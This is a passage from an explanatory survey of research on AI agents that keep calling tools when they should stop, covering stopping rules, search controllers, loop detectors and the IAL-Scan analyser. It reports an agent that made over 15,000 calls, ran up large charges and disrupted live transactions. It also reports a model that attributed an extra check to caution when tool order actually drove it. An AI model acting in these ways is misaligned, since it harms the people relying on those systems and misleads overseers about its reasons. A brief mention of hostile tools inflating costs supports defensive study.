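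The researchers also ran the same rule on random judgments, which helps separate the gain due to the model's judgments from the gain due to making the agent answer at all. The random judgments were "useless" as often as the model's own, but at arbitrary moments. Based on average success rates, the random version achieved about three quarters of the rule's gain for Qwen2.5-7B, half for Llama-3.1-8B and a fifth for Qwen3-8B. The model's judgments therefore add something, but for two of the three small models, making the agent answer at all accounts for half of the gain or more.

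Two other comparisons support this conclusion. A simple program that labeled a result useless if it shared few words with the question did about as well as the model's judgments. In a hindsight calculation on four failure patterns, the best simple policy for Qwen3-8B, if calls were free, was to force an answer at the last action, which would have scored 1.5 points more than the run-length rule. If calls are free and the limit is well chosen, a harness that makes every run end with an answer is nearly enough. The run-length rule is for the usual case, where calls cost something and nobody knows the right limit.

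The rule adds three to five model calls per question because the harness prompts the model for a judgment after every result. Each reply is one word long, but the model must process the history again to produce it. Zhang and colleagues found that a keyword search can replace these calls for agents that write down their reasoning. Searching the first two sentences of the agent's next thought usually reveals whether it found the last result useless. For Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen3 models, this kept success within one point of the original rule. It failed for Qwen2.5-7B, which seldom writes such a judgment.

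The rule's other drawback appears when a tool recovers late. In the six main patterns, a tool that recovers at all does so after at most three failures, so a threshold of five is high enough. The researchers also tested a tool that recovers after five failures, just when the harness gives up on it. Qwen3-8B's success fell from 41.0% without the rule to 19.7% with it, and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. The two weaker models lost nothing, as they rarely answered correctly that late anyway. When the tool recovered after four failures, the rule did no clear harm, though a five-point loss for Qwen3-8B remained just possible. A team using such a rule therefore has to know how its own tools fail. A low threshold suits a search index that is down for a week, but a service that refuses every request for half a minute and then works again needs a higher one, or a pause before retrying.

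### Why the judgment doesn't lead to a stop

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, argue instead that the judgment itself is at fault, because models become less objective about a search once they have made it. They collected 245 sets of search results that three human annotators had all found clearly irrelevant. Each model saw the results either as the outcome of its own search or as outside reference material, and had to choose between opening a page and revising the query. Almost all models rejected the irrelevant results more often when the search wasn't presented as their own, by roughly 15% to 30%.

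This bias can't explain what happened with the broken search tool, because the copied conversation included the agents' own searches and they still called 97–100% of the results useless. The tasks differ, since a paragraph about a river is easier to dismiss than a real search result that merely fails to help. *From Inertia to Objectivity* also scores only what the model does next, so a model that recognised the results as irrelevant but opened a page anyway would count as biased. Some of the measured bias may therefore come from models that, like the agents with the broken tool, recognised results as useless but didn't act on that judgment.

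Another possible explanation is that the agents expected more searching to help. In copies of the conversation, the researchers asked each model to estimate the chance of success if the agent continued and if it answered at once. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, which may be part of the cause for that model, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering. The estimates also didn't predict behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443.

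These estimates are only what a model writes when asked, and the question omitted how many actions remained. A more serious objection is that it was not unreasonable for the unaided agents to keep searching. Nobody had told them that silence counted as wrong, that calls were limited, or that a tool which had failed five times would stay broken. A careful person in the same position might also prefer one more search to a guess. The evidence from the unaided runs is therefore weaker than the 97–100% suggests. The price condition answers most of the objection, because the agents then knew the limit, the penalty and the cost, and the small models still paid for calls up to the deadline, although they did not know whether the tool would recover.

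The remaining problem is that the agents failed to turn their judgment into action, and Zhang and colleagues consider this step the missing piece. That describes the gap without explaining it, but other experiments have found similar gaps. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 models choose repeatedly among buttons with unknown payouts. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even then, 64% of their choices went to the best button they had already tried when they should have explored. Gemma 2 explored too little, whereas the searching agents explored too long, so the two cases are similar only in the gap between reasoning and choice. Gemma 2 is also an old and fairly small family of models.

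Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, looked inside models for the source of tool-use errors. They first measured which questions each of four small models could answer reliably without a tool. The models called tools they didn't need, or failed to call ones they did need, on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of factual questions. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed a tool. In most of the errors, the classifier's prediction was correct but the model did the opposite. When the classifier's prediction determined whether the model called a tool, such errors fell by 35–77%.

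They ran this correction on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which were also both in the experiment with the broken tool. As with the enforced rule, software outside the model reads a signal that the model already produces and makes the decision for it. But a readable signal doesn't prove that the model "knows" anything in the ordinary sense. The classifier may be detecting features that make a problem hard, such as the length of a sum, even if the model never uses those features when it chooses.

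Some extra calls seem to depend on factors unrelated to the task. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) gave a DeepSeek model a list showing which key opened a door. The model could open the door directly or inspect a key first, but the instructions said that inspecting would only repeat the list. It inspected first in 14 of 48 sessions, and in three of those it had already named the right key. When a short exchange about penguins being birds preceded the same task, it inspected in none of 48 sessions. In a related test with two working keys, the model inspected before opening the door in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was listed first, and in 1 of 12 when it was listed second. When asked afterwards for its reasons, the model cited caution and never mentioned the order of the tools.

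Yin's checks each used one extra call and did no harm, and the results come from a single model in a toy setting. Still, they are a reason not to accept an agent's explanation without checking it, since the clerk's agent could easily have described its second reputation check as due diligence.

### Newer and better-trained agents

Results from Claude Sonnet 5 partly support the expectation that this weakness will disappear as models improve. Anthropic released the model in June 2026 and, as Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) reports, made it the default for free users. With nothing added to the prompt, it answered 69 of 100 questions under permanent failure. In a separate run, the enforced rule took effect on 65 questions. The unaided model used up all its actions on 29 of those, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 282 of 284.

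Its stopping also partly followed the evidence. The researchers hadn't saved most of its judgments, so they ran an unplanned analysis that compared, at the same step, tools that failed from the start with tools that failed from the third result on. The contrast was +0.12 (95% interval +0.05 to +0.18). The enforced rule still raised its success under permanent failure from 40% to 51%, though the gain over all six patterns, 2.2 points on 100 questions, could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues used stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Sol, to label data but didn't test them as agents. Such models may well base their stopping on the evidence more often.

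Reasoning at length doesn't reliably solve the problem. When the tool failed permanently, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of the questions in reasoning mode and 11% without it. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the model in reasoning mode answered 47% of the questions before the tool had returned a real result. Across four patterns, reasoning raised the model's success rate from 46.4% to 54.0% when it wasn't told the budget, but lowered it from 57.6% to 52.5% when it was told.

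Search-R1 was trained to search, but it also didn't learn to stop at the right time. When search failed permanently, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched to the end of its budget on 45%. Its training rewarded correct final answers, and Ye and colleagues suspect that this kind of training encourages wasted calls.

### Failures that look like answers

An irrelevant paragraph is unusually easy to recognize as a failure. Real tools more often return something on the right subject that is out of date, incomplete or beside the point. Zhang and colleagues approximated this with two tools, one that returned paragraphs from the question's own library that didn't contain the answer, and another that returned the right pages with the crucial sentences removed. Across both tools, the four open models judged 76–97% of these results useless, but after five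 such judgments in a row they stopped to answer on 2–23% of questions. The gap between judging results useless and stopping remained, though it was smaller for some models.

Weaker judgment also makes the enforced rule less effective, because one mistaken "useful" resets the count. If a model recognises a useless result 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it judges five in a row correctly 86% of the time. If it recognises one only 76% of the time, that falls to 25%. On the pages without their crucial sentences, Qwen3-32B judged five results in a row useless on only 122 questions, compared with 284 for irrelevant paragraphs. The rule still raised success a little on those pages, but the stated budget did better for all four models.

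The second reputation check on the payroll clerk's alert resembles these pages more than a paragraph about a river. It ran correctly and returned a true statement about the right address, and an agent might well have called it useful. Forcing an answer also suits trivia better than alerts. Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer 40% of the questions because it had learned much of Wikipedia in training, but no model has learned whether a particular clerk approved a login at 2:10 a.m. For an alert, the harness could keep the same count and, at five, remove access to the lookups and ask for a referral instead of a verdict.

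## Research agents that keep searching after they stop finding anything new

Deep research agents answer hard questions by running dozens of searches. Their search tool works, unlike the one in the broken-tool experiment, where agents called the results useless and kept searching, so it is harder to tell when further searching is pointless. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) measured when seven such agents stopped making progress and built a controller that redirects or ends the search.

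Two of the agents, ReAct and WebWeaver, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other five (GLM-4.7, GPT-oss-20b, Tongyi-DR, AgentCPM-Explore and AgentCPM-Report) used open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. Every search returned five documents, and a run could last up to 100 steps. The questions came from three collections in which people had marked which documents were relevant.

| Collection | Questions | Documents | Relevant documents per question |
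|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830, with short answers | 100,000 web pages | 6.1 |
| NeuCLIR | 74 | 10 million, translated from Chinese, Russian and Persian | 6.4 |
| LegalSearch | 100 | Passages from 100,000 legal documents | 10.4 |

### Asking for an answer at every step

To find out when an agent could first have answered, the researchers copied the conversation at each step and questioned the agent in the copy, as in the broken-tool experiment. They told it that it had run out of room and must give its most likely answer, or reply "no candidate" if the evidence was insufficient. They could measure accuracy at each step only on BrowseComp-Plus, because it was the only collection with short answers to check.

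For all three collections, they also computed recall, the share of the relevant documents that the agent's searches have returned so far. If a question has six relevant documents and the first five searches return three of them, recall is 0.5. Recall can't fall as the agent keeps searching, and a flat curve means the searches are returning no new relevant documents.

Recall rose over the first steps and then levelled off in all three collections, while the agents kept searching. On BrowseComp-Plus, the accuracy of WebWeaver, ReAct, GPT-oss-20b and AgentCPM-Report was close to its final value after several steps. AgentCPM-Explore also came close to its final accuracy early, but it tended to stop once it had the right answer. GLM-4.7 and Tongyi-DR kept improving gradually, so stopping them early would have meant fewer correct answers.

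In one run that Soudani and colleagues use as an illustration, the answer was available at step 8, but the agent didn't stop until step 23. The 15 extra steps may not all have been wasted, because the agent had no confirmation that the answer was right and may have had good reason to check it. But checking helps only if it turns up something new, and over the first 20 steps, searches by the agents in the study increasingly returned documents they had already retrieved.

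The agents leveled off before they had found everything. Together, the seven agents missed about 20% of the relevant documents in BrowseComp-Plus, 35% in LegalSearch and 40% in NeuCLIR.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) found the same pattern in six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, including some with much larger models. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches added no new relevant document. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as runs that ended in a right one, and most of the extra length came after the last useful search.

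Liu and Zhu describe these long endings as "rational continuation under failed retrieval", because an agent that hasn't found the answer has a reason to keep looking. In 48–64% of the wrong runs, the agent never found a document that contained the answer. Stopping such a run saves money, but only a better query could have produced the right answer.

The strongest agent, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of the questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, only one of them after the last useful one. The weakest, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33 searches, and made 19 after the last useful one.

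### A second measurement

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) varied the maximum number of searches per question from 0 to 19 for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. Half of their 1,188 questions, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, have no definite answer, and the correct response is to say so.

On the answerable questions, accuracy rose sharply with the first search and levelled off at a limit of about seven searches. On the unanswerable ones, the share of correct responses fell from 52.3% without search to 46.3% at a limit of 19. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy over both kinds was 60.85% at a limit of three and 60.05% at 19. Over the same range, the number of tokens used per correct response roughly doubled, from about 4,700 to 9,100.

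More searching probably makes a model less likely to decline to answer, because documents mostly record what people know. For the unanswerable questions, only 13–22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer. When all of them did, the models declined about 90% of the time or more. Telling the models that they could decline raised the share of correct responses to unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 60.2%, averaged over six models, and lowered the share for answerable questions by 1.5 points.

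Xie and colleagues also replayed runs that had ended in a correct response, cutting off the last searches to find the smallest number that still gave a correct one. Six models had made an average of 0.620 searches per question and needed only 0.364. They searched about 70% more than necessary, but because they searched so little overall, this was roughly one unnecessary search for every four questions. The calculation leaves out runs that ended incorrectly, which tend to have the longest stretches of useless searching.

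### Catching repeated calls

The simplest sign of a stalled search is a repeated call, and several harnesses check for it. OpenHands, a platform for programming agents, by default flags an agent as stuck when the same action has produced the same result four times. It also flags an agent that alternates between two actions for six cycles. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) inserts a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) checks for three identical calls among the last 20, so other calls in between don't hide the repetition. It warns the agent first, and if the call comes up again, it pauses to ask the user.

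*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a call as a loop only if both the call and its result match an earlier step. By this definition, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls. The figure rose to 57.3% when the harness summarized the history every time it passed 4,096 tokens. That is a very tight limit, but long runs in practice also need summaries. In a direct test, the model repeated its latest call 3.3% of the time when the history contained a record of it, and 48.8% when the researchers had deleted the record.

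Blocking repeated calls avoids running the tool again, but it doesn't stop the agent from proposing them. Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks with a blocker that returned the earlier result, and in 69.8% without one. Training the agent to avoid repeats worked better. *DeLoop* uses each repeated call as a bad example and the agent's next non-repeating call as a good one. This cut the share of runs with loops from 57.3% to 6.1% and the number of steps from 15.0 to 4.7, with about the same success rate.

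All these detectors miss loops in which the inputs change, a weakness that OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many firms' models, acknowledges in the documentation for its own detector. In one run, for example, the agent Tongyi-DR tried to find which university the director Gregory Hoblit had attended by searching for his name with "attended", then "education", then "alma mater". The exact-match detectors would treat these as different calls. Liu and Zhu use a looser test, which flags consecutive queries if they share at least 85% of their combined distinct words. "Gregory Hoblit attended" and "Gregory Hoblit education" share two of four distinct words, or 50%, so this test doesn't flag them either.

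By that test, near-identical repeats were at most 5.0% of any agent's moves in Liu and Zhu's study, even though more than three quarters of searches found nothing new. A repeat detector takes little compute and is worth having, but in this kind of work it would catch only a small part of the waste. Repetition may be more common in other kinds of work. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million search requests from outside agents to a research service, and found that near-duplicate queries were most common in fact-seeking sessions and increased as those sessions went on.

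### Four signals of progress

Soudani and colleagues therefore examine the search results as well as the queries. After each step *t*, they compute four signals that don't require knowing the right answer.

| Signal | Formula |
|---|---|
| Novelty | Documents in this result that no earlier search returned ÷ all documents in this result |
| Coverage | Sum of the scores of the question's criteria ÷ number of criteria |
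| Query difference | 1 − cos(*q*ₜ, *q*ₜ₋₁) |
| Closeness to the question | cos(*q*ₜ, *x*) |

The criteria are the separate things that the agent has to establish. Each scores 1 if the evidence covers it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all. In the last two formulas, *q*ₜ is the current query, *q*ₜ₋₁ is the previous one and *x* is the user's question. A language model converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine, cos, is closer to 1 the more similar two texts are in meaning.

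The payroll clerk's alert illustrates novelty and coverage. Suppose the agent has three criteria: what kind of address the login came from, whether such a login is usual for the account, and whether the clerk made it. Here, novelty means new facts rather than new documents.

| Lookup | Facts returned | Novelty | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reputation service | No abuse reports; commercial VPN | 2/2 = 1 | (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.33 |
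| 2. Login history | First VPN use; approved on the clerk's phone | 2/2 = 1 | (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83 |
| 3. Second reputation service | No abuse reports | 0/1 = 0 | 0.83 |
| 4. Address registry | VPN company; date of registration | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.83 |

The third criterion gets half a point because the approval came from the clerk's phone, though the clerk may not have knowingly given it. Coverage stops rising after lookup 2, so the agent should have stopped there. Novelty falls to 0, then rises to 0.5 at lookup 4 because of a registration date that is irrelevant to the case.

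Counting facts instead of documents changes the result. Soudani and colleagues count documents, which works when every search draws on the same collection. Enrichment tools each return a separate record, so by that count all four lookups would have a novelty of 1, and the agent would seem to be making perfect progress. A team using novelty for alerts has to compare the contents of the records, which is harder than comparing document IDs.

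### A controller that can redirect the search

After each search, the controller, a separate prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives the current signals, their recent history and its own earlier decisions. It then chooses one of three actions:

- **Continue** leaves the agent alone.
- **Intervene** calls a model that explains why the search is stuck and writes a substantially different query. The harness runs the query and adds the explanation and the results to the agent's history.
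- **Stop** makes the agent write its final answer from what it has.

The prompt sets no numerical thresholds. Novelty is the main signal, and query difference and coverage support or qualify it. Closeness to the question matters only when it drops very low, which is a sign that the agent has drifted off the subject. The controller should stop a run only after novelty has stayed near zero for many steps and several interventions have failed.

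The table shows the results on BrowseComp-Plus, without and with the controller.

| Agent | Searches per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-Report | 14.4 → 18.2 | 11.7% → 12.0% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 28.3 → 27.0 | 23.0% → 26.4% |
| AgentCPM-Explore | 29.6 → 21.7 | 30.5% → 29.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 50.3 → 36.8 | 32.0% → 34.9% |
| ReAct | 35.3 → 25.4 | 35.7% → 39.1% |
| Tongyi-DR | 77.8 → 33.6 | 37.9% → 47.9% |
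| WebWeaver | 75.0 → 50.7 | 47.8% → 51.3% |

On average, the agents made 14 fewer searches and their accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, with a maximum gain of 10 points. The controller's own model calls added about 10% to the agents' reasoning and search time, which was less than the time saved by searching less.

Tongyi-DR has a large effect on these averages. On average, the other six agents made about 9 fewer searches and gained about 2 points. Liu and Zhu found that 38% of Tongyi-DR's runs in their own tests ended without an answer, mostly because the history no longer fit into the model's context. Some of its gain here may therefore come from having to answer before the context fills up, as with the random judgments in the broken-tool experiment. That can't be the whole explanation, because its recall also rose from 48.4% to 59.0% with fewer than half the searches.

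The controller reduced searches much less consistently on the other two collections. On NeuCLIR, the average fell by 4 searches, but only because Tongyi-DR and AgentCPM-Explore searched far less. The other five agents searched more with the controller. On LegalSearch, three agents searched more. Recall usually rose, but AgentCPM-Explore on NeuCLIR was a clear exception. Its searches fell from 25.5 to 12.5 and its recall fell from 52.1% to 42.5%, a statistically significant loss.

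### Which signals do the work

The researchers also ran the controller with some of its signals removed, but they kept closeness to the question in every run. The table gives searches per question and correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus for three of the agents.

| Signals available | GLM-4.7 | Tongyi-DR | WebWeaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 50.3; 32.0% | 77.8; 37.9% | 75.0; 47.8% |
| All | 36.8; 34.9% | 33.6; 47.9% | 50.7; 51.3% |
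| All except coverage | 35.3; 33.9% | 31.3; 49.1% | 42.1; 51.8% |
| All except novelty | 14.7; 26.9% | 18.1; 45.6% | 25.6; 43.2% |
| Query difference only | 51.8; 36.5% | 57.2; 46.3% | 74.0; 51.2% |

Without the novelty signal, the controller ended runs far too early, and two of the three agents did worse than with no controller at all. With query difference alone, GLM-4.7 and WebWeaver searched about as much as before but answered more questions correctly. Their accuracy gain therefore seems to come mostly from the redirected queries, and the reduction in searching mostly from the novelty signal.

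Coverage made little difference to accuracy here, although it usually improved recall. Coverage hurt results on the other two collections, where a model had to write the criteria. On NeuCLIR, it lowered Tongyi-DR's recall from 55.6% to 47.9%. The main results leave coverage out for these two collections, which probably makes the controller look slightly better than it is. Security teams are in a better position because they can write the criteria themselves. WARDEN's list of relevant evidence for each type of alert would be an obvious starting point.

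### Three runs

The controller helped most in a run where the agent, Tongyi-DR, had to identify an actress who had gone to prison over a play that she and her husband produced in the early 1970s. Without the controller, Tongyi-DR repeated generic searches for 89 steps and gave no answer. With the controller, it started the same way. The first intervention was based on a guess that the country was Turkey, and it didn't help. The second was based on Greece under its military dictatorship, and all five search results were relevant. Tongyi-DR correctly named Tzeni Karezi at step 13.

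The Hoblit searches come from a run that the controller made longer. An intervention had helped the agent identify the correct answer, the actor Edward Norton, at about step 29. The one remaining clue depended on Hoblit's university, which no document in the collection mentioned. The agent kept rephrasing the query and the controller kept suggesting new angles, so the agent didn't answer until step 63. Without the controller, it answered at step 32. An intervention can help only if a better query exists. There isn't one for the clerk's alert, and a controller like this could easily send the agent to a third reputation service.

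In another run, the controller ended the search too soon, at step 13. The agent had found the short film it was looking for and was checking whether the director had made another on the same subject, but the final answer never named the film. Without the controller, the agent had answered correctly after 37 steps.

Among the BrowseComp-Plus runs that the controller stopped, 35% found more relevant documents than the same agent had found without it, and 18% found fewer. Some of these differences are chance variation between runs, but the figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that stopping never cut off productive searches.

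### When new is useless and old is useful

Novelty doesn't measure relevance. In the actress's case, the search about Turkey returned five documents the agent hadn't seen, giving it the maximum novelty score of 1, but none of them was relevant. WARDEN's discoveries about former employees' privileges would also have scored well, since they were new and concerned the right company.

A document can also be useful after it stops counting as new. A novelty count treats a document as seen once it appears in search results, even if the agent hasn't opened it. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined successful runs by Tongyi-DR in which the harness listed earlier results separately. Of the documents that the agent opened and found useful, 26.7% had come up in an earlier search. The number of new documents also normally falls as a run continues. In 26,482 other runs by the same agent, the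 first search returned ten new documents out of ten, the second averaged 7.6, and searches from the eighth onwards averaged 3.9. A stopping rule with a fixed novelty threshold could therefore end a run that is progressing normally.

Repeating a query is sometimes right because the data may have changed. If the clerk's agent checks the login history again at 2:40, it may find that someone has logged in from a second country. Agents are poor at judging when to repeat a query. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, asked people whether an agent should call a tool again or rely on an earlier result, given the time that had passed. Even with timestamps on every message, no model scored above 65% for agreement with their answers, where guessing would score 50%. The models tested are now more than a year old, but a harness needn't rely on a model's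 judgment here. It can give each kind of result an expiry time, perhaps a few minutes for a login history and a month for an address registration, and count a repeated call as waste only if the earlier result hasn't expired.

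## Agents whose loops have no effective limit

The controller for research agents sometimes misjudged whether a search was still making progress. A fixed limit applies whether or not the calls are useful, so it ends the run even when every other safeguard has failed. Some agents have no fixed limit, or have one that doesn't cover the loop that goes wrong.

A global financial-services company used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounting ledger. The agent could read and write the company's billing databases directly. One record contained a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), and the tool the agent called to format the record failed. With no attacker involved, the agent kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 API calls (requests to other software services), ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

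These details come from Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), which retells a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026) by Mandiant, Google's security consulting business. Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) also reports the sum. Churchill doesn't name the company or the model, or say which service was so expensive, whether the harness had a call limit set too high or none at all, or how the company stopped the agent.

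The figures are odd. They work out to more than four calls a second, at an average of up to $3.33 each. The faster of the two Elastic agents that Jewitt compared took about ten seconds per model call, so 15,000 calls in a row would take it about 42 hours. Either many calls ran at the same time or most of them didn't go to a language model. The price per call is also about 16 times the cost per turn of Alderson's 100-turn programming session. A very long history or a costly service of some other kind could explain that.

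Churchill recommends checking a budget before every paid call, and stopping to ask a person when a tool fails in a way the agent can't resolve. Both would have helped here. Churchill writes that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the fault, which is probably true of simulated attacks, but a test with a few damaged records might well have caught it. A limit on calls would not have protected the databases, because an agent with 200 permitted calls can still make 200 bad changes. To protect them, Churchill suggests letting the agent only propose corrections, which a person or a separate check then applies.

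### How an analyser finds loops without a limit

One company's bill doesn't show how common the underlying fault is. To look for it in public code, Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that reads an agent's source code without running it. (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop".)

Searching code for loops would not be enough to find agents without an effective limit, because nearly every agent has a loop and many are written without a loop statement. In LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, a developer can declare that the "model" step leads to the "tools" step and that "tools" leads back to "model". The program then repeats the two steps. Searching for the word "max" would not be enough either, because the limit it finds may belong to a different loop.

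IAL-Scan therefore works in stages:

1. It translates the code into a common list of facts, such as model calls, tool calls, additions to the history, exits and limits. It has translation rules for eight frameworks.
2. It connects these facts in a graph and finds every group of steps from which the program can get back to where it started. It ignores exits and limits at this stage, because they affect how a repetition ends and not whether the program can repeat.
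3. It keeps the groups that can repeat something costly, such as a model call, or that keep adding to the history.
4. It works out what decides whether the loop continues. This may be a counter, the model's output, a tool's result, an error or the state of some remote system.
5. It checks whether a limit applies to the whole repeated path.

IAL-Scan's third stage finds the model call and the growing history in the web-search loop from the project bisheng. The fourth stage finds that the model's output controls the loop's exit, so IAL-Scan doesn't count that exit as a limit. The fifth stage finds no other limit.

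The code also contains a "break", the usual command for leaving a loop, but it leaves only the inner loop that goes through the tool requests in a single reply. If the model requests any tool other than web search, the program leaves the inner loop without adding anything to the history. The outer loop then sends the model the same prompt again, and the model may well repeat its request.

IAL-Scan's definition of a covered loop is fairly generous. A limit counts if the framework applies it by default or the program reads it from its configuration, even though someone could set the configured value very high. A limit doesn't count if the developer has disabled it, if the program can bypass it, or if it applies to only part of the repeated path.

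### 68 loops in 47 projects

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public repositories of agents written in Python, containing 33.4 million lines of code. They left out frameworks, tutorials and isolated examples. The analysis flagged 340 possible loops in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the relevant code for each and discarded all but 74. Two of the researchers read these independently, and the team confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

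| Pattern | Loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls for as long as the model requests them | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents with no limit on turns | 14 | 13 |
| Cycles in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 | 2 |
| Agents that run, delegate to or evaluate other agents | 5 | 4 |

In the most common pattern, as in the accounting incident, a failure leads straight to another attempt. LiteRAG, a small project, asks a model for a plan and tries to read the reply as structured data. If that fails, the code discards the error and asks again, with no limit on attempts. A virtual assistant that Nvidia published as a template for other developers has a similar fault. When the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again,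 repeating this until it gets a reply that isn't empty.

Both loops would be sensible with a limit of three, because models sometimes return a malformed reply and a second attempt usually fixes it. The danger is an input that fails every time, such as the corrupted null value in the ledger.

Of the 68 loops, 19 would eventually end by accident, because the history or other stored state grows with each repetition until the prompt no longer fits into the model's context. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model accepts 200,000, the loop can still run for 200 steps and process 20.1 million tokens before it stops. A retry loop that sends the same prompt each time doesn't have this limit.

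The six false alarms are useful to anyone who reviews such code by hand, because each loop did have a limit, but in an unexpected place. Two workflows, for example, kept their counters outside the loop body, and another project relied on a default limit of three iterations that didn't appear in its own code.

An outsider may also be able to set off these loops. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can't change the code but can send prompts, documents or links that affect what the model and its tools return. In experiments, hostile tools have increased an agent's costs up to 658-fold.

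### Why 68 is not a failure rate

The researchers read code and didn't observe the agents running, so a confirmed case means that nothing in the program is certain to stop the loop. The bisheng function, for example, may never have run for more than three searches. Dividing 47 by 6,549 to get 0.7% therefore doesn't measure how often agents run out of control, which would require a count of runs. Some of these agents may have no users, because a repository needed only one star on GitHub to enter the sample.

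The sample probably contains more than 68 such loops. To look for missed cases, Hou and colleagues gave the same task to Codex and, separately, sent files directly to GPT-5.5. These two methods flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan had not reported, and the researchers confirmed seven as real. The seven included tool-call loops that developers had written by hand and agent-to-agent conversations with no working end condition.

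But this comparison covered only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already flagged something. Nobody checked the other 6,285 for missed loops. The direct method also read only 12,958 of the 34,634 Python files in those 264 projects, and Codex reached its time limit or failed in 75 of them.

The filtering step may also have removed real cases. When the researchers repeated it with the same 340 candidates, GPT-5.5 kept 64 of the 68 confirmed loops in the second run and 60 in the third. The first run kept all 68 only because the researchers had compiled the list of confirmed loops from that run's output. It probably discarded a few real loops too, and the paper describes no manual check of the 266 candidates it rejected.

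The comparison between methods favours IAL-Scan because the 68 loops are, by definition, ones that IAL-Scan had found. Codex found 50 of them and used about 34 times as many tokens per project as IAL-Scan. That is still a good result for a general programming agent limited to three minutes per project, and a team with only one agent to check could reasonably start by asking a programming agent to do it.

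The sample also says little about commercial agents, whose code is mostly private, or about agents in other programming languages.

### The limits that frameworks provide

The missing limits are not due to missing features. Hou and colleagues list a built-in one for each of the main frameworks:

| Framework | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Maximum iterations | Limits the rounds of the agent's loop; the documentation warns that disabling it may cause an infinite loop |
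| LangGraph | Recursion limit | Limits the steps through the workflow and raises an error when the run exceeds it |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Maximum turns | Limits the turns and raises an error when the run exceeds it |
| CrewAI | Maximum iterations | Limits the rounds of the agent's loop |
| AutoGen | Termination conditions | End a conversation between agents, for instance after a number of turns or at an agreed message |

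A limit of 20 means different things in different frameworks. LangGraph counts steps, and a typical agent takes one step to call the model and another to run the tools, so 20 steps are about ten rounds. In a framework that counts turns, 20 means 20 replies from the model, and each reply can request several tool calls. An agent that looks up four things at a time could make 80 lookups within that limit, so a team that pays per lookup needs a separate count of lookups.

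AutoGen offers a choice of end conditions, and a developer can set one and still have no effective limit. If two agents discuss a draft until one of them writes "DONE", they could continue indefinitely because neither is certain to write it. A maximum number of turns would stop them whatever they wrote. AutoGen accounts for 22 of the 68 confirmed loops, second to LangGraph with 23, but the study doesn't show how many projects in the sample used each framework, so we can't tell which one developers misuse most often.

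In the OpenAI and LangGraph frameworks, a run that reaches its limit ends with an error, which the developer's own code has to handle. If that code treats every error as a temporary fault and restarts the agent, reaching the limit triggers another run.

### Why an inner limit does not bound an outer loop

Suppose the team that handles the payroll clerk's alert gives its agent a strict limit of four lookups. A second model then checks the agent's report and sends it back if it doesn't establish who logged in. Each time the report comes back, the agent starts again with another four lookups.

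No lookup can establish whether the clerk knowingly approved the login, so an honest report will fail the check on every attempt. The agent can make up to *k* lookups per attempt, but nothing limits the number of attempts, *r*, so the maximum total, *r* × *k*, has no bound.

| Attempts | Lookups with a limit of 4 per attempt | Lookups with a shared budget of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
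| 10 | 40 | 12 |
| 100 | 400 | 12 |

Hou and colleagues note that a cap on an inner agent's turns doesn't limit an outer loop that evaluates the agent's work and reruns the agent, unless the cap also applies to the outer loop.

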